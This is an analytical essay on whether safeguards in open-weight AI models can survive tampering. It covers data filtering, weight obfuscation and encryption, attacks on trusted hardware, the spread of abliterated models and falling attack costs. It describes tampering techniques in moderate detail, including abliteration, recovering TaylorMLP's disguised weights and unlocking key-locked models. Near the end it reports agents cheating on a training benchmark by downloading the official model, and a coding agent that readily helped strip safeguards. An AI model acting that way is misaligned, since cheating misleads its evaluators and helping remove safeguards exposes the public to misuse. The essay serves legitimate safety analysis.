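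Their results on training order show the reverse, that a model can contain all of the information and still be slow to recover it. Suppose a model's output is a single weight. It trains on one harmful example, whose answer is +1 or −1, and on 99 safe examples whose answer is 0, with steps of size 0.1. If the harmful example comes first, each later step shrinks its effect by a tenth, and the weight ends at about +0.000003 or −0.000003, so its sign still gives the answer. But an attacker using steps of the same size needs 11 of them to get the loss on the harmful example down to 0.05, the same number as for a model that never saw the example.

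But the attacker doesn't have to train the first model, because the sign of its weight gives the answer. The second model's weight is exactly zero, so studying it reveals nothing. Filtering therefore restores secrecy in a narrow sense, since nobody can read a text out of weights that the text never influenced. It doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to learn the same text from another copy.

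### A rewrite that speeds up the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models with the same rewrite that had made the miniature BERT easier to retrain. It multiplies the query weights in attention by a factor and divides the key weights by the same factor, which takes a single pass over those weights.

With a factor of 8, plain gradient descent on the rewritten model has the same effect as training the original with steps 64 times as large for the keys and 64 times as small for the queries.

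The attack trained all of the model's weights on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, four at a time, for 293 updates. The researchers held back another 100 questions to test whether the model had learned anything beyond the answers it had seen. They ran each attack three times, with the training questions in a different order each time.

| Model | Rewrite | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
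|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | None | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Queries × 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Queries ÷ 24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After the rewrite, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. In the last row, the unfiltered model had read all the dangerous texts, but a rewrite that removed nothing made it learn more slowly than the filtered model and left it with a lower held-out score. A long recovery time is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because a developer could cause it by rewriting the weights, much as SpecDef does.

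The introduction to the October paper goes further, saying that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering once you account for how the weights are written. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. A score on training questions partly measures memorised answers. On the held-out questions, the rewrite closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap, leaving the filtered model six points behind. With only 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by five points, so the remaining gap might be real or noise.

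The comparison is also uneven because the researchers chose a rewrite that sped up the filtered model but didn't try one that might have sped up the unfiltered model. A filter's benefit is the difference in speed between the fastest attacks on the two models, and the unfiltered model may have had more speed to gain. The researchers used only one learning rate and plain gradient descent, and their account of how the rewrite changes training doesn't necessarily apply to other methods. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, so it can't show what would happen in a longer one.

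Rosati and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they describe the result as a limit on what a developer can certify from missing information alone. They say that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, and that a guarantee would need further assumptions about how the attack proceeds. That reading seems right, because the proof rules out one kind of guarantee for every model, while the experiment shows that one well-known measurement depends heavily on how the weights are written down.

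### How much text the holder needs

If the secret is then held in a body of text rather than in the weights, the protection filtering gives depends on how much of that text an attacker needs and who else has it.

Restoring filtered medical knowledge seems to take little text. *DETER* tested some models protected only by filtering out medical documents, up to a fifth of the training text. After training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, a filtered model with a billion parameters could predict such papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart. The models with 113 million parameters needed about 130,000 tokens, so making the model nine times larger didn't make recovery harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attackers used 305 million tokens. The ability to predict medical prose is probably much easier to recover than the ability to give expert answers on a narrow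 subject, and *DETER* used the learning rate that worked fastest for each model. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable, but they do show how much the amount of text needed depends on the subject and the attack.

Removing individual words and phrases from training data can work better than removing whole documents. One reason to filter this way is that models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

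Filtering by token also made tampering harder. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to bring the token-filtered model back to normal as to undo RMU, a common unlearning method. With document filtering, the attacker needed only one and a half times as many. The advantage was smaller in the *DETER* tests, where filtering by token was about twice as effective as filtering by document at a billion parameters.

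An attacker can download the missing protein data from a public database. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of their filtered models' lost ability by fine-tuning them on the removed viral sequences, using up to about $80 of computing. The attack cost more for larger models but was still cheap at 3 billion parameters. They call filtering moderately effective at lowering a model's performance on viruses, but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data.

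Text about biological weapons may be harder to get. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that good training data will become the main obstacle for attackers, since WMDP's data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and cover only a fairly harmless substitute for the dangerous knowledge. Someone collecting the dangerous knowledge itself would need expert help to know what to include. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how far this would hold attackers back. Filtering comes closest to keeping a secret when the missing knowledge is unpublished, because the model's holder can look up anything in the scientific literature.

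## Can released weights be made secret again?

Filtering keeps a set of texts out of the model, but other people may have copies of them. A developer could instead hide the weights by publishing a model that people can run on their own computers but can't read. The developer would then have a secret again, and the holder would be in much the same position as someone with a film player or a bank card. Researchers have tried scrambling the program, disguising or locking the weights, and encrypting them for special hardware.

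### Scrambling a program

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can make sense of its code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, gave the idea an exact meaning. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a new program O(P) that has to meet three conditions:

1. O(P) gives the same outputs as P.
2. O(P) is not enormously longer than P.
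3. O(P) is a *virtual black box*. Anything an attacker can efficiently work out from its code, they could also have worked out by sending inputs to P and looking at the outputs.

To state the third condition precisely, let A be any efficient attacker who reads the code and answers a yes-or-no question about it. There must be an efficient simulator S, which can only send inputs to P, such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S(P) = yes]|

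is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as programs get larger.

A model protected like this would have no readable weights to fine-tune and no activations to edit. But Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can protect every program this way. The simplest version of their counterexample uses two programs. The first contains two secret 128-bit numbers, α and β, and has two modes. Mode 1 returns β if the input is α, and 0 otherwise. Mode 2 takes another program as input and returns 1 if that program turns α into β, and 0 otherwise. The second program is identical except that its mode 1 always returns 0.

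An attacker who can only send inputs will never guess α, so both programs appear to return 0 every time. But an attacker who has the code can copy it, set the copy to mode 1 and feed it to the original in mode 2. The first program then returns 1 and the second returns 0. Scrambling the code doesn't help, because the attacker only has to run it.

Barak and colleagues extended the proof to obfuscators that take unlimited time, to obfuscators that only roughly preserve a program's outputs, and to a class of simple circuits called TC0. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. A threshold gate is a basic model of a neuron, so TC0 circuits are fairly similar to neural networks.

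The theorem shows only that some programs in each class can't be hidden. The examples are contrived, and a language model has no mode for testing its own code, so the proof doesn't rule out hiding a particular model. Barak and colleagues also left open whether obfuscation could work for narrow classes of programs, such as password checkers, and whether a weaker guarantee was possible.

The weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, is that if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. Barak and colleagues saw only "very slight" hope of achieving it. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed how to build it from four assumptions that they consider well founded. In a later survey, they reduced the number to three and noted that many assumptions behind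 earlier attempts had turned out to be false.

This guarantee leaves open what the scrambled program reveals, but Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient method of this kind hides differences between programs roughly as well as any other obfuscator could. The known constructions are far too slow for a language model, which does billions of multiplications for every token.

### What a perfect black box would still allow

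Even if someone made obfuscation fast and perfect, a holder could still misuse the model. The virtual black box condition requires that the holder learn no more than someone who can only query the model, but it doesn't limit what the model answers. The holder still writes the whole prompt, so they can paste in a textbook chapter or prefill the answer. Prefilling did much less damage than abliteration in the tests by Kuo and colleagues, so a holder who couldn't edit the weights would get much less out of a model that refuses reliably than one who could. An online service can also watch for dangerous questions and ban customers, but nobody does that for a program on the holder's own computer.

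The holder can also imitate the model. Barak and colleagues make this point about watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a program's owner. If an attacker can learn what a program does by running it, they can write a new program that does the same thing without the mark. Similarly, an attacker can train a second model on the first one's outputs, which is called distillation. The copy has readable weights that the attacker can fine-tune.

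A developer could limit imitation by requiring users to get permission for each question. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that runs locally but works properly only with the owner's permission. The user sends the owner h(x), a short code computed from the question x. The owner uses a secret key to turn this code into a permission, p, and the model needs both x and p to give a good answer.

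If a program checked the permission first and then ran the model, the holder could delete that check like any other on their own machine. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to mix the check into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would ruin the model. They prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model and nobody can forge the owner's permissions.

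They also prove that enough permitted answers allow imitation anyway. An attacker who collects

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers can train a copy whose average squared error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is a constant, and d measures how complicated the family of possible models is. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. For a model with billions of weights, d is probably in the billions too, so this theorem alone shouldn't worry a developer much. But an attacker who cares about one subject doesn't need to copy everything else, and the theorem gives only a number of answers that is sufficient, so fewer might do.

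The owner can limit N by refusing permissions. Whether the owner can refuse dangerous questions depends on h. Cheng and colleagues suggest that h could be a cryptographic commitment, which would keep the question private, so the owner could not tell a dangerous question from a harmless one. If the owner can read the questions, it can judge them, but the user loses privacy, which is one of the main reasons to run a model locally.

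### Disguised weights

Some developers have tried a cheaper approach: publishing the weights in a form that works but hides the originals. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines three games for judging these schemes. In each game, the developer trains the original weights W and publishes a transformed version, W′, that gives the same answers.

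| Game | What the attacker gets | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | W′ | By producing weights very close to W |
| Efficient inference | W′ and a question | By getting the answer W′ would give, with less computing than W′ needs |
| Indistinguishability | W′ and two different sets of original weights, trained on the same data | By telling which set W′ came from more often than chance allows |

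The efficient inference game is for schemes that deliberately make the free version slow so that the developer can sell a faster one. The game has to limit the attacker's computation, since otherwise the attacker could distil W′ into a faster model.

All three games are about secrecy. Yang and colleagues mention preventing misuse and "further unintended modification" as additional goals, but none of the games covers either. A scheme can hide the original weights perfectly and still leave the model easy to alter. Suppose the developer of the tiny model that multiplies by 2 and then by 3 publishes only the product, 6. People can't tell which two weights produced the 6, but they can still change it to a 7.

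Yang and colleagues tested their definitions on TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme that makes a model up to eight times slower. In part of each layer, a language model passes a number x through a fixed curve and multiplies the result by a weight w. TaylorMLP hides w and x and instead publishes w times the curve's height at x, w times its slope there, and several similar products. A user's computer can combine these to approximate the layer's output for inputs near x. The scheme's designers said that fine-tuning the published version was infeasible.

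An attacker can remove w by dividing one product by another, because w appears in all of them. Suppose the curve is x², whose slope is 2x, and the developer publishes w·x² = 45 and w·2x = 30. Dividing the first by the second gives x/2 = 45/30, so x = 3 and w = 45/9 = 5. The curves in real models are more complicated, but a computer can solve the same kind of equation numerically.

The attack worked on six models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. It recovered at least 99.76% of the weights that TaylorMLP had disguised, each to within 1% of its true value. Attacking the largest model took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics card and cost about $0.22.

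Yang and colleagues conclude that TaylorMLP also fails the other two games. Their proof for efficient inference assumes that recovering the weights takes much less work than answering one question with W′, which is doubtful when recovery takes several minutes. But an attacker has to recover the weights only once and can then answer every later question at full speed. The developer also can't easily switch to a better scheme, because the attacker already has W′.

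### Models that need a key

Another idea is to train a model that works only when the user supplies a secret key. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, describes a version that adds almost no computing. The developer keeps a secret matrix, B. For each use, the program combines the rows of B in random proportions to make a fresh key, k, and uses it to adjust the model's activations, h, partway through the calculation:

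h′ = h × (1 + γ · tanh(k))

The tanh function keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1, and γ sets its strength. During training, the model learns to give good answers with keys made from B and to reject other keys.

An image classifier trained this way was right 90.3% of the time with a correct key and never with a wrong one. GPT-2, a small language model, had a perplexity of 14.77 with a correct key and about 42,000 without one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between for the next token, so the output without the key was useless.

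The weights aren't encrypted, though, and everything the model learned is still in them. Yan tested this on a model that recognises handwritten digits, acting as an attacker who has the weights but doesn't know B. Without a key, the model rejected 99.2% of the images. Yan removed the "reject" option from the last layer and fine-tuned the model on 50 labelled images. That restored its accuracy to 97.9%, while a new model trained on the same 50 images reached 64.8%.

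Yan doesn't claim that the lock is cryptographically secure, and says that it depends on keeping B secret and can be broken by someone with leaked weights and a little labelled data. The attacks were only on the digit model, so a large language model might take more work to unlock. But releasing a model's weights openly is itself the leak Yan warns about. The developer also can't give B to approved users without trusting all of them, because anyone with B can make a working key.

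### Weights that only protected hardware can open

A secure element can keep a small key from the person holding it, but it has far too little memory for a model's weights. For those, a developer would need a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that keeps its code and data from the rest of the machine. A release would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file.
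2. The holder starts an approved program inside a TEE, and the processor signs an attestation report on what is running.
3. The developer's server checks the report and sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
4. The program decrypts the weights and answers questions. It has no command for copying or retraining them, and the processor encrypts whatever it writes to the computer's memory.

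*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on expert interviews, describes this as a way for companies with closed models to run them on customers' servers without losing control of the weights. Size used to be a serious obstacle. *SecureInfer* (2025) notes that fitting a whole language model inside a TEE is often infeasible because of limited memory and speed. But newer server processors can protect far more memory, and some AI chips have a protected mode.

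*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's older TEEs for PCs supported up to 512 megabytes of encrypted memory and the server versions support up to a terabyte, but that the makers gave up some protections to allow this. The server versions no longer detect when someone has altered memory or put back old data. They also use deterministic encryption, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. Someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values and, with enough care, work out what they are.

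### Attacks on protected hardware

Researchers have exploited these weaknesses with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a server's memory and its slot. KU Leuven announced the Battering RAM attack in September 2025. A year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a device that makes the processor accept old data as new. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs no extra hardware.

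| Attack | Cost | What it affected | What the attackers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers | Read protected data |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000, second-hand | Intel and AMD servers | Copy an Intel attestation key and forge reports |
| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel and AMD servers | Tamper with protected programs, and forge reports on Intel |
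| Mior, September 2026 | No hardware | AMD servers | Read and change protected memory, or forge reports |

Attack costs have fallen a lot. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment that can watch a server's memory. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5, the current type. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which a model's holder already has.

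Forged attestation reports are the worst problem for a developer who releases encrypted weights. Chuang and colleagues took the attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign reports for programs running without any protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA chip's attestation from another computer as their own. A developer's server that trusted such reports would send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, whose user could then save and publish the decrypted weights.

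Fixing deterministic encryption will take new chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies it as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail, and says that fixing it means changing the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't make this change with an update. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its protection isn't meant to stop physical attacks.

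AMD's position makes sense for the usual customer, a business that rents computers in a guarded data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, explains that the design treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but assumes the company will not physically attack the hardware. A developer who releases weights to the public would have to make the same assumption about everyone who holds them, including the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

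Some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking a processor's location or by accepting only processors listed as being in secure buildings. A developer could do the same, but only people using approved data centres could run the model. Even there, other parts of the system may expose the weights. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with access to the AI chips, or to the network connecting them, could potentially reach the weights without breaking any trusted software.

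### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device, a secure weight module, to protect closed models from the best-equipped attackers, including governments. It would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Banks' security modules protect keys this way, but the new device would need to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip.

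The chip would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. It would write the weights once into a separate store, connected to the rest of the chip only by fixed paths. A monitor would check for invalid operations, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. In principle, this design would prevent interposer attacks, because the weights would never travel over exposed wires.

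Gekker and colleagues think the full module is several years from production. They cite estimates that it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance that can withstand attacks by a government. Chip makers are starting to offer more physical protection for smaller uses. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a press release from November 2026, announces tamper-resistant versions of an AI chip meant for use outside data centres.

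Even a perfect module would still output answers, and people could train a copy of the model on them. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses and say the field must address it before the modules can reach their full potential. They suggest returning only a few likely next tokens instead of all the probabilities, hiding the model's reasoning, adding noise, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions. Monitoring is easier in a company's data centre than in a user's home.

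### What users would lose

Hiding the weights would remove much of what people want from an open-weight model. Cheng and colleagues list what users get from an ordinary release, including control over how the model runs and the freedom to fine-tune it and combine it with other systems. The table compares an ordinary release with weights in protected hardware and with an online service.

| | Ordinary open weights | Weights in protected hardware | Online service |
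|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the user's own machine | Yes | Yes, with the right chip | No |
| Can keep questions private | Yes | Yes, if the approved program doesn't report them | Usually not |
| User can inspect the weights | Yes | No | No |
| User can fine-tune the model | Freely | Only as the developer allows | Only as the company allows |
| Keeps working if the developer closes | Yes | Perhaps, on machines that already have the key | No |

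A model in protected hardware isn't fully open-weight, because people can run it but can't read or alter its weights. Researchers couldn't inspect its weights for backdoors or study how it represents a subject. The developer could allow some fine-tuning inside the TEE. Gekker and colleagues encourage work on protected fine-tuning, mainly to guard companies' own training. But the developer would then have to decide which training data to accept, as online fine-tuning services already do.

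A developer might try to keep more of a model open by hiding only the dangerous part. They could publish a filtered model with readable weights and put the missing knowledge in an encrypted add-on for approved laboratories. If the encryption and the hardware held, nobody else could read the add-on. But anyone with the readable model could still train it on published papers to restore the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues easily restored the missing ability in their filtered protein models this way, and encrypting a copy of that ability wouldn't have made it harder.

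## Where do the precedents make model protection look easier than it is?

Chip cards removed most counterfeiting, and the Xbox One's security lasted more than 12 years, although attackers had the card or the console in their hands. But much of that protection came from what banks and Microsoft could still do after the product left the factory, or from obstacles that each new thief had to overcome again. A developer who publishes weights can't count on either, so these precedents don't show that patient engineering will eventually protect published models too.

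### Nobody can recall a download

After attackers published WinDVD's keys, AACS LA could revoke them on later discs. Similarly, a bank that learns of a cloned card can block the account. In both cases, the defender still controlled something the attacker wanted, either new films or the customer's money.

Companies that run models on their own servers are in a similar position. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A developer can make an open-weight model harder to find by ending support for it, but people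 who already have copies can keep using and sharing them.

Some DRM and console failures were permanent too. Nobody could take back a decrypted film, and Nintendo couldn't fix the flaw in the Switches it had already sold. But the damage shrank over time because customers wanted the next film or console. Someone who wants help with a pathogen has no reason to upgrade from a model that already provides it, so an old release can stay dangerous long after its developer has fixed the problem in a new one.

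The best reply is to delay publishing the weights, since nobody can undo that step. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the counterterrorism centre at West Point, the Chinese company Moonshot began serving its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Eleven days is not long to find out how people misuse a model. People also use a served model with its safeguards in place, so a staged release reveals little about what the model will do after tampering.

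A developer could also keep part of the model back permanently. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, describes split deployment, in which the developer publishes some layers and runs the rest on its own servers. It could then switch off the private layers, as a bank blocks a card. Casper says researchers still have to make such schemes secure and efficient enough to compete, and users would again depend on the developer's servers.

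### The attacker moves last

The boot code in the chip was the only critical part of the Xbox One that Microsoft couldn't replace. After publishing a model, a developer can't replace any of the weights in the copies people have downloaded. Attackers can study those copies for as long as they like and use methods invented after the release.

This second-mover advantage makes any measured recovery time provisional, because new attacks keep appearing while the weights stay the same. The attacker also decides how much training to do. Zloczower and colleagues continued training 72 defended models, and all of them became more harmful. An attacker can instead choose a kind of attack the developer did not prepare for. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try low-effort methods such as abliteration and prefilling before fine-tuning.

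An attacker also loses little by failing. A bank card locks after a few wrong PINs, but a model's holder can work on a copy of the file, so a failure wastes only some computing time. If a safeguard withstands 95% of the settings an attacker might choose, an attacker who tries 40 at random has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of finding at least one that works. Hossain and colleagues also made 40 attempts at a time, using a search program that chose settings better than random selection would.

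Developers can attack their own models before release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than others already available, and released gpt-oss. Hundreds of abliterated versions have appeared since.

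Those versions don't prove OpenAI wrong, because its test already assumed that people would remove the safeguards. OpenAI tested whether the release would add much danger, which is a sensible question. But Transformer objects that the baseline for comparison shifts with each release. If every developer may publish something slightly more dangerous than the last release, the danger could grow a lot over many releases without any of them failing the test.

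### One altered copy serves everyone

Cloning a YubiKey gives access to one person's account, but a single decrypted copy of a film can be shared with everyone. A model is more like the film, except that a single upload can include all of the model's capabilities.

Three recent counts show how common this has become. They come from Casper (November 2025), 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), and a Michigan Public radio report, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

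| Count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Casper, November 2025 | Hugging Face models that a search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" brings up | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs, January 2024 to early March 2026 | Hugging Face entries linked to removing safeguards, including copies | 12,360 |
| The same | Original altered models only | 3,471 |
| Michigan Public, May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |

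The counts measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 10a Labs figures also depend on a language model that sorted 17,727 candidates, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement. Still, the tenfold rise in abliterated models since 2024 is too large to be explained by differences in definition alone.

Most of the 12,360 entries are copies that volunteers made by compressing an altered model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. On average, they made 2.4 compressed versions of each original. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals. Removing an original therefore achieves little, because the copies are in other accounts and file formats and on other websites.

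Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so Hugging Face could remove about half of them by closing those accounts. One has disappeared from the site, along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs says those models are still available elsewhere. The developer of Heretic, a popular tool for removing refusals, told reporters he is working to keep it available if websites start taking such models down.

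These numbers are better evidence of how easily altered models spread than of the harm they do. About 41% of the entries are small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The most common use of the 1,643 programs built on altered models was as an uncensored chatbot. 10a Labs classed 25% of the programs as explicitly malicious, and the rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The counts mainly cover models altered to refuse fewer requests. They don't show whether anyone has restored filtered knowledge of biological weapons and shared the result, and someone who had might prefer to keep quiet about it.

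Large models are harder to alter and to run, but that may not matter for long. *Guardrails Under Test* says that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and have also stripped them from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion, which at 16 bits each would take up 5,600 gigabytes, far too much for a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this size a logistics barrier, because one operator in a permissive country could run a stripped version and sell access to anyone. It also notes that stripping a model this large is uncertain and often makes it perform worse.

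Sharing also weakens cost barriers. If undoing a safeguard costs $10,000, the safeguard stops people who can't afford that only until someone who can uploads the modified model.

### The price of an attack keeps falling

Computing gets cheaper every year, but this barely weakens a 128-bit key. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. At that rate, an attacker guessing keys on a fixed budget can search a keyspace about 0.6 bits larger (log₂ 1.49) each year. Adding six bits to the key offsets a decade of this progress.

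A model's developer has no such cheap remedy, and attacks on models can already cost very little. By a rough 2026 estimate, the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 training steps on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, cost about $200 in computing. Undoing the paper's data filtering could cost more, since the model withstood most of those attacks, or less, since Rosati and colleagues later raised the same model's score in far fewer steps.

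Suppose a developer wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years, perhaps to allow time for other defences against biological weapons. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor r each year, it has to cost this much today:

C = $10,000 × r³

The 2026 estimate used two values of r. The lower value, 1.4, accounts only for cheaper chips. The higher value, 4.2, multiplies that by 3 to account for better algorithms and data, which reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. The table adds versions that use Epoch AI's current figure for chips.

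| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost, r | Cost needed today |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips, older figure | 1.4 | $27,000 |
| Cheaper chips, current figure | 1.49 | $33,000 |
| Older chip figure and software improving 3 times a year | 4.2 | $740,000 |
| Current chip figure and software improving 3 times a year | 4.47 | $890,000 |
| Current chip figure and software improving 10 times a year | 14.9 | $33 million |

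Even in the first row, the safeguard would have to cost about 140 times as much to undo as the $200 one, and in the $740,000 row about 3,700 times as much.

The chip figure is fairly solid. Epoch AI fitted it to the chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and gives a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66, which would put today's cost between $25,000 and $46,000. The figure is based on peak specifications and purchase prices, but most attackers would rent chips, so their costs could fall faster or more slowly.

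The software figure is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess that the training computing needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the least computing that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. The Epoch post warns that such trend lines often rest on a handful of models and can give absurd results, but it gives little reason to think that 3 is too high.

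The software figure probably doesn't belong in this calculation, because it measures how quickly it gets cheaper to train a model from scratch, and the attacker starts with a finished model. The Epoch author thinks most of the gains come from better data and from a few changes that pay off more as training runs get larger. Neither obviously helps someone who is fine-tuning a fixed model on 300 million tokens. Better fine-tuning methods would help, but nobody has measured how fast those improve. For undoing a safeguard, the rows that count only cheaper chips are probably more accurate, although a single clever attack could make them irrelevant.

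Software progress matters more for the ceiling, the cost of training a comparable model without any safeguards. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on DNA, cost an estimated $10 million. With cheaper chips alone, the cost of training an equivalent would take almost 14 years to fall below $100,000 at the older rate. With software progress, it would take just over three years if the cost fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, and less than two if it fell by a factor of 14.9. So even a perfect safeguard on such a model would lose most of its value fairly soon if software keeps improving.

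The remaining hope is that larger models are much harder to attack. If the cost of undoing a safeguard grows in proportion to model size, attacking a 700-billion-parameter model would cost about $20,000 today, which falls short of even the easiest target in the table. To reach $740,000, the cost would have to grow nearly with the square of the model's size. The medical filtering results in *DETER* suggest slower growth. Larger models needed slightly fewer tokens to recover, and although each token took more compute, total compute rose a little less than in proportion to size. All of those models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

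The estimate may be too low, because recovering a score on WMDP-style questions may cost less than recovering real skill. But a $10,000 barrier might also have little effect on anyone able to make a biological weapon, because producing and weaponizing the organism requires a laboratory, and somebody who can pay for that can probably pay for the fine-tuning. The laboratory work might stop people without that kind of money, even if the model helped them.

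### Software that does the attacker's engineering

Breaking into a secure element takes skill and equipment each time, even after researchers have worked out the method, but they can turn an attack on a model into a program that anyone can run.

In November 2025, Heretic reduced abliteration to a command or two. Before that, a user needed specialist software and a working knowledge of a model's internals. Michigan Public reports that the process can now take as little as a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told its reporter that the work once required a senior data scientist and now needs only a laptop costing about $400. He sells protection against such models, but figures from 10a Labs support his account. Producers published about 338 original altered models a month in the four and a half months after Heretic's release, up from about 89 a month before it, and the number of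 producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out takes more work. The attacker has to collect training texts, choose settings and fix whatever goes wrong. AI agents, which are models that can write and run code unaided for hours, are becoming able to do this kind of work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pre-trained model, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a test in a subject such as mathematics or programming. The agents received no training data or instructions on method, but they could search the web. Each run cost up to about $30 in chip rental.

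In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was the agent and had to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to write short programs. Its first training attempt was too slow and ran out of time after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data from 203,178 examples to 20,000, tried again, and then found and downloaded a file that the test software was missing. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in agent fees.

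Agents have improved quickly at training models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9% across all the tests, Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2%. The models' official versions, which expert teams trained with far more computing power, averaged 51.1%. On one narrow task, using software tools, an agent beat the experts by training a model to score 89%, compared with 67% for the official version. But when shown a few worked examples, the models scored 18.1% even before the agents trained them, so part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models how to format an answer.

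*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for newer agents on one of the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol brought it to 36.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.8% and Kimi K3 to 30.3%, against 44.8% for the official version. Kimi K3's result may matter most, because its weights are public. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can refuse to help with tampering or ban the customer, but nobody can do that to an attacker who runs Kimi K3 or pays someone else to run it.

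Neither paper tested whether agents can remove safeguards. On the LessWrong forum, omara reports in *omara's Shortform* that a commercial coding agent readily helped remove them when told that the work was research. This is one person's account, though it is consistent with the other evidence. Rank and colleagues also caught agents cheating by downloading the official version of a model instead of training their own. That shortcut would suit an attacker, since thousands of altered models are already available to download.

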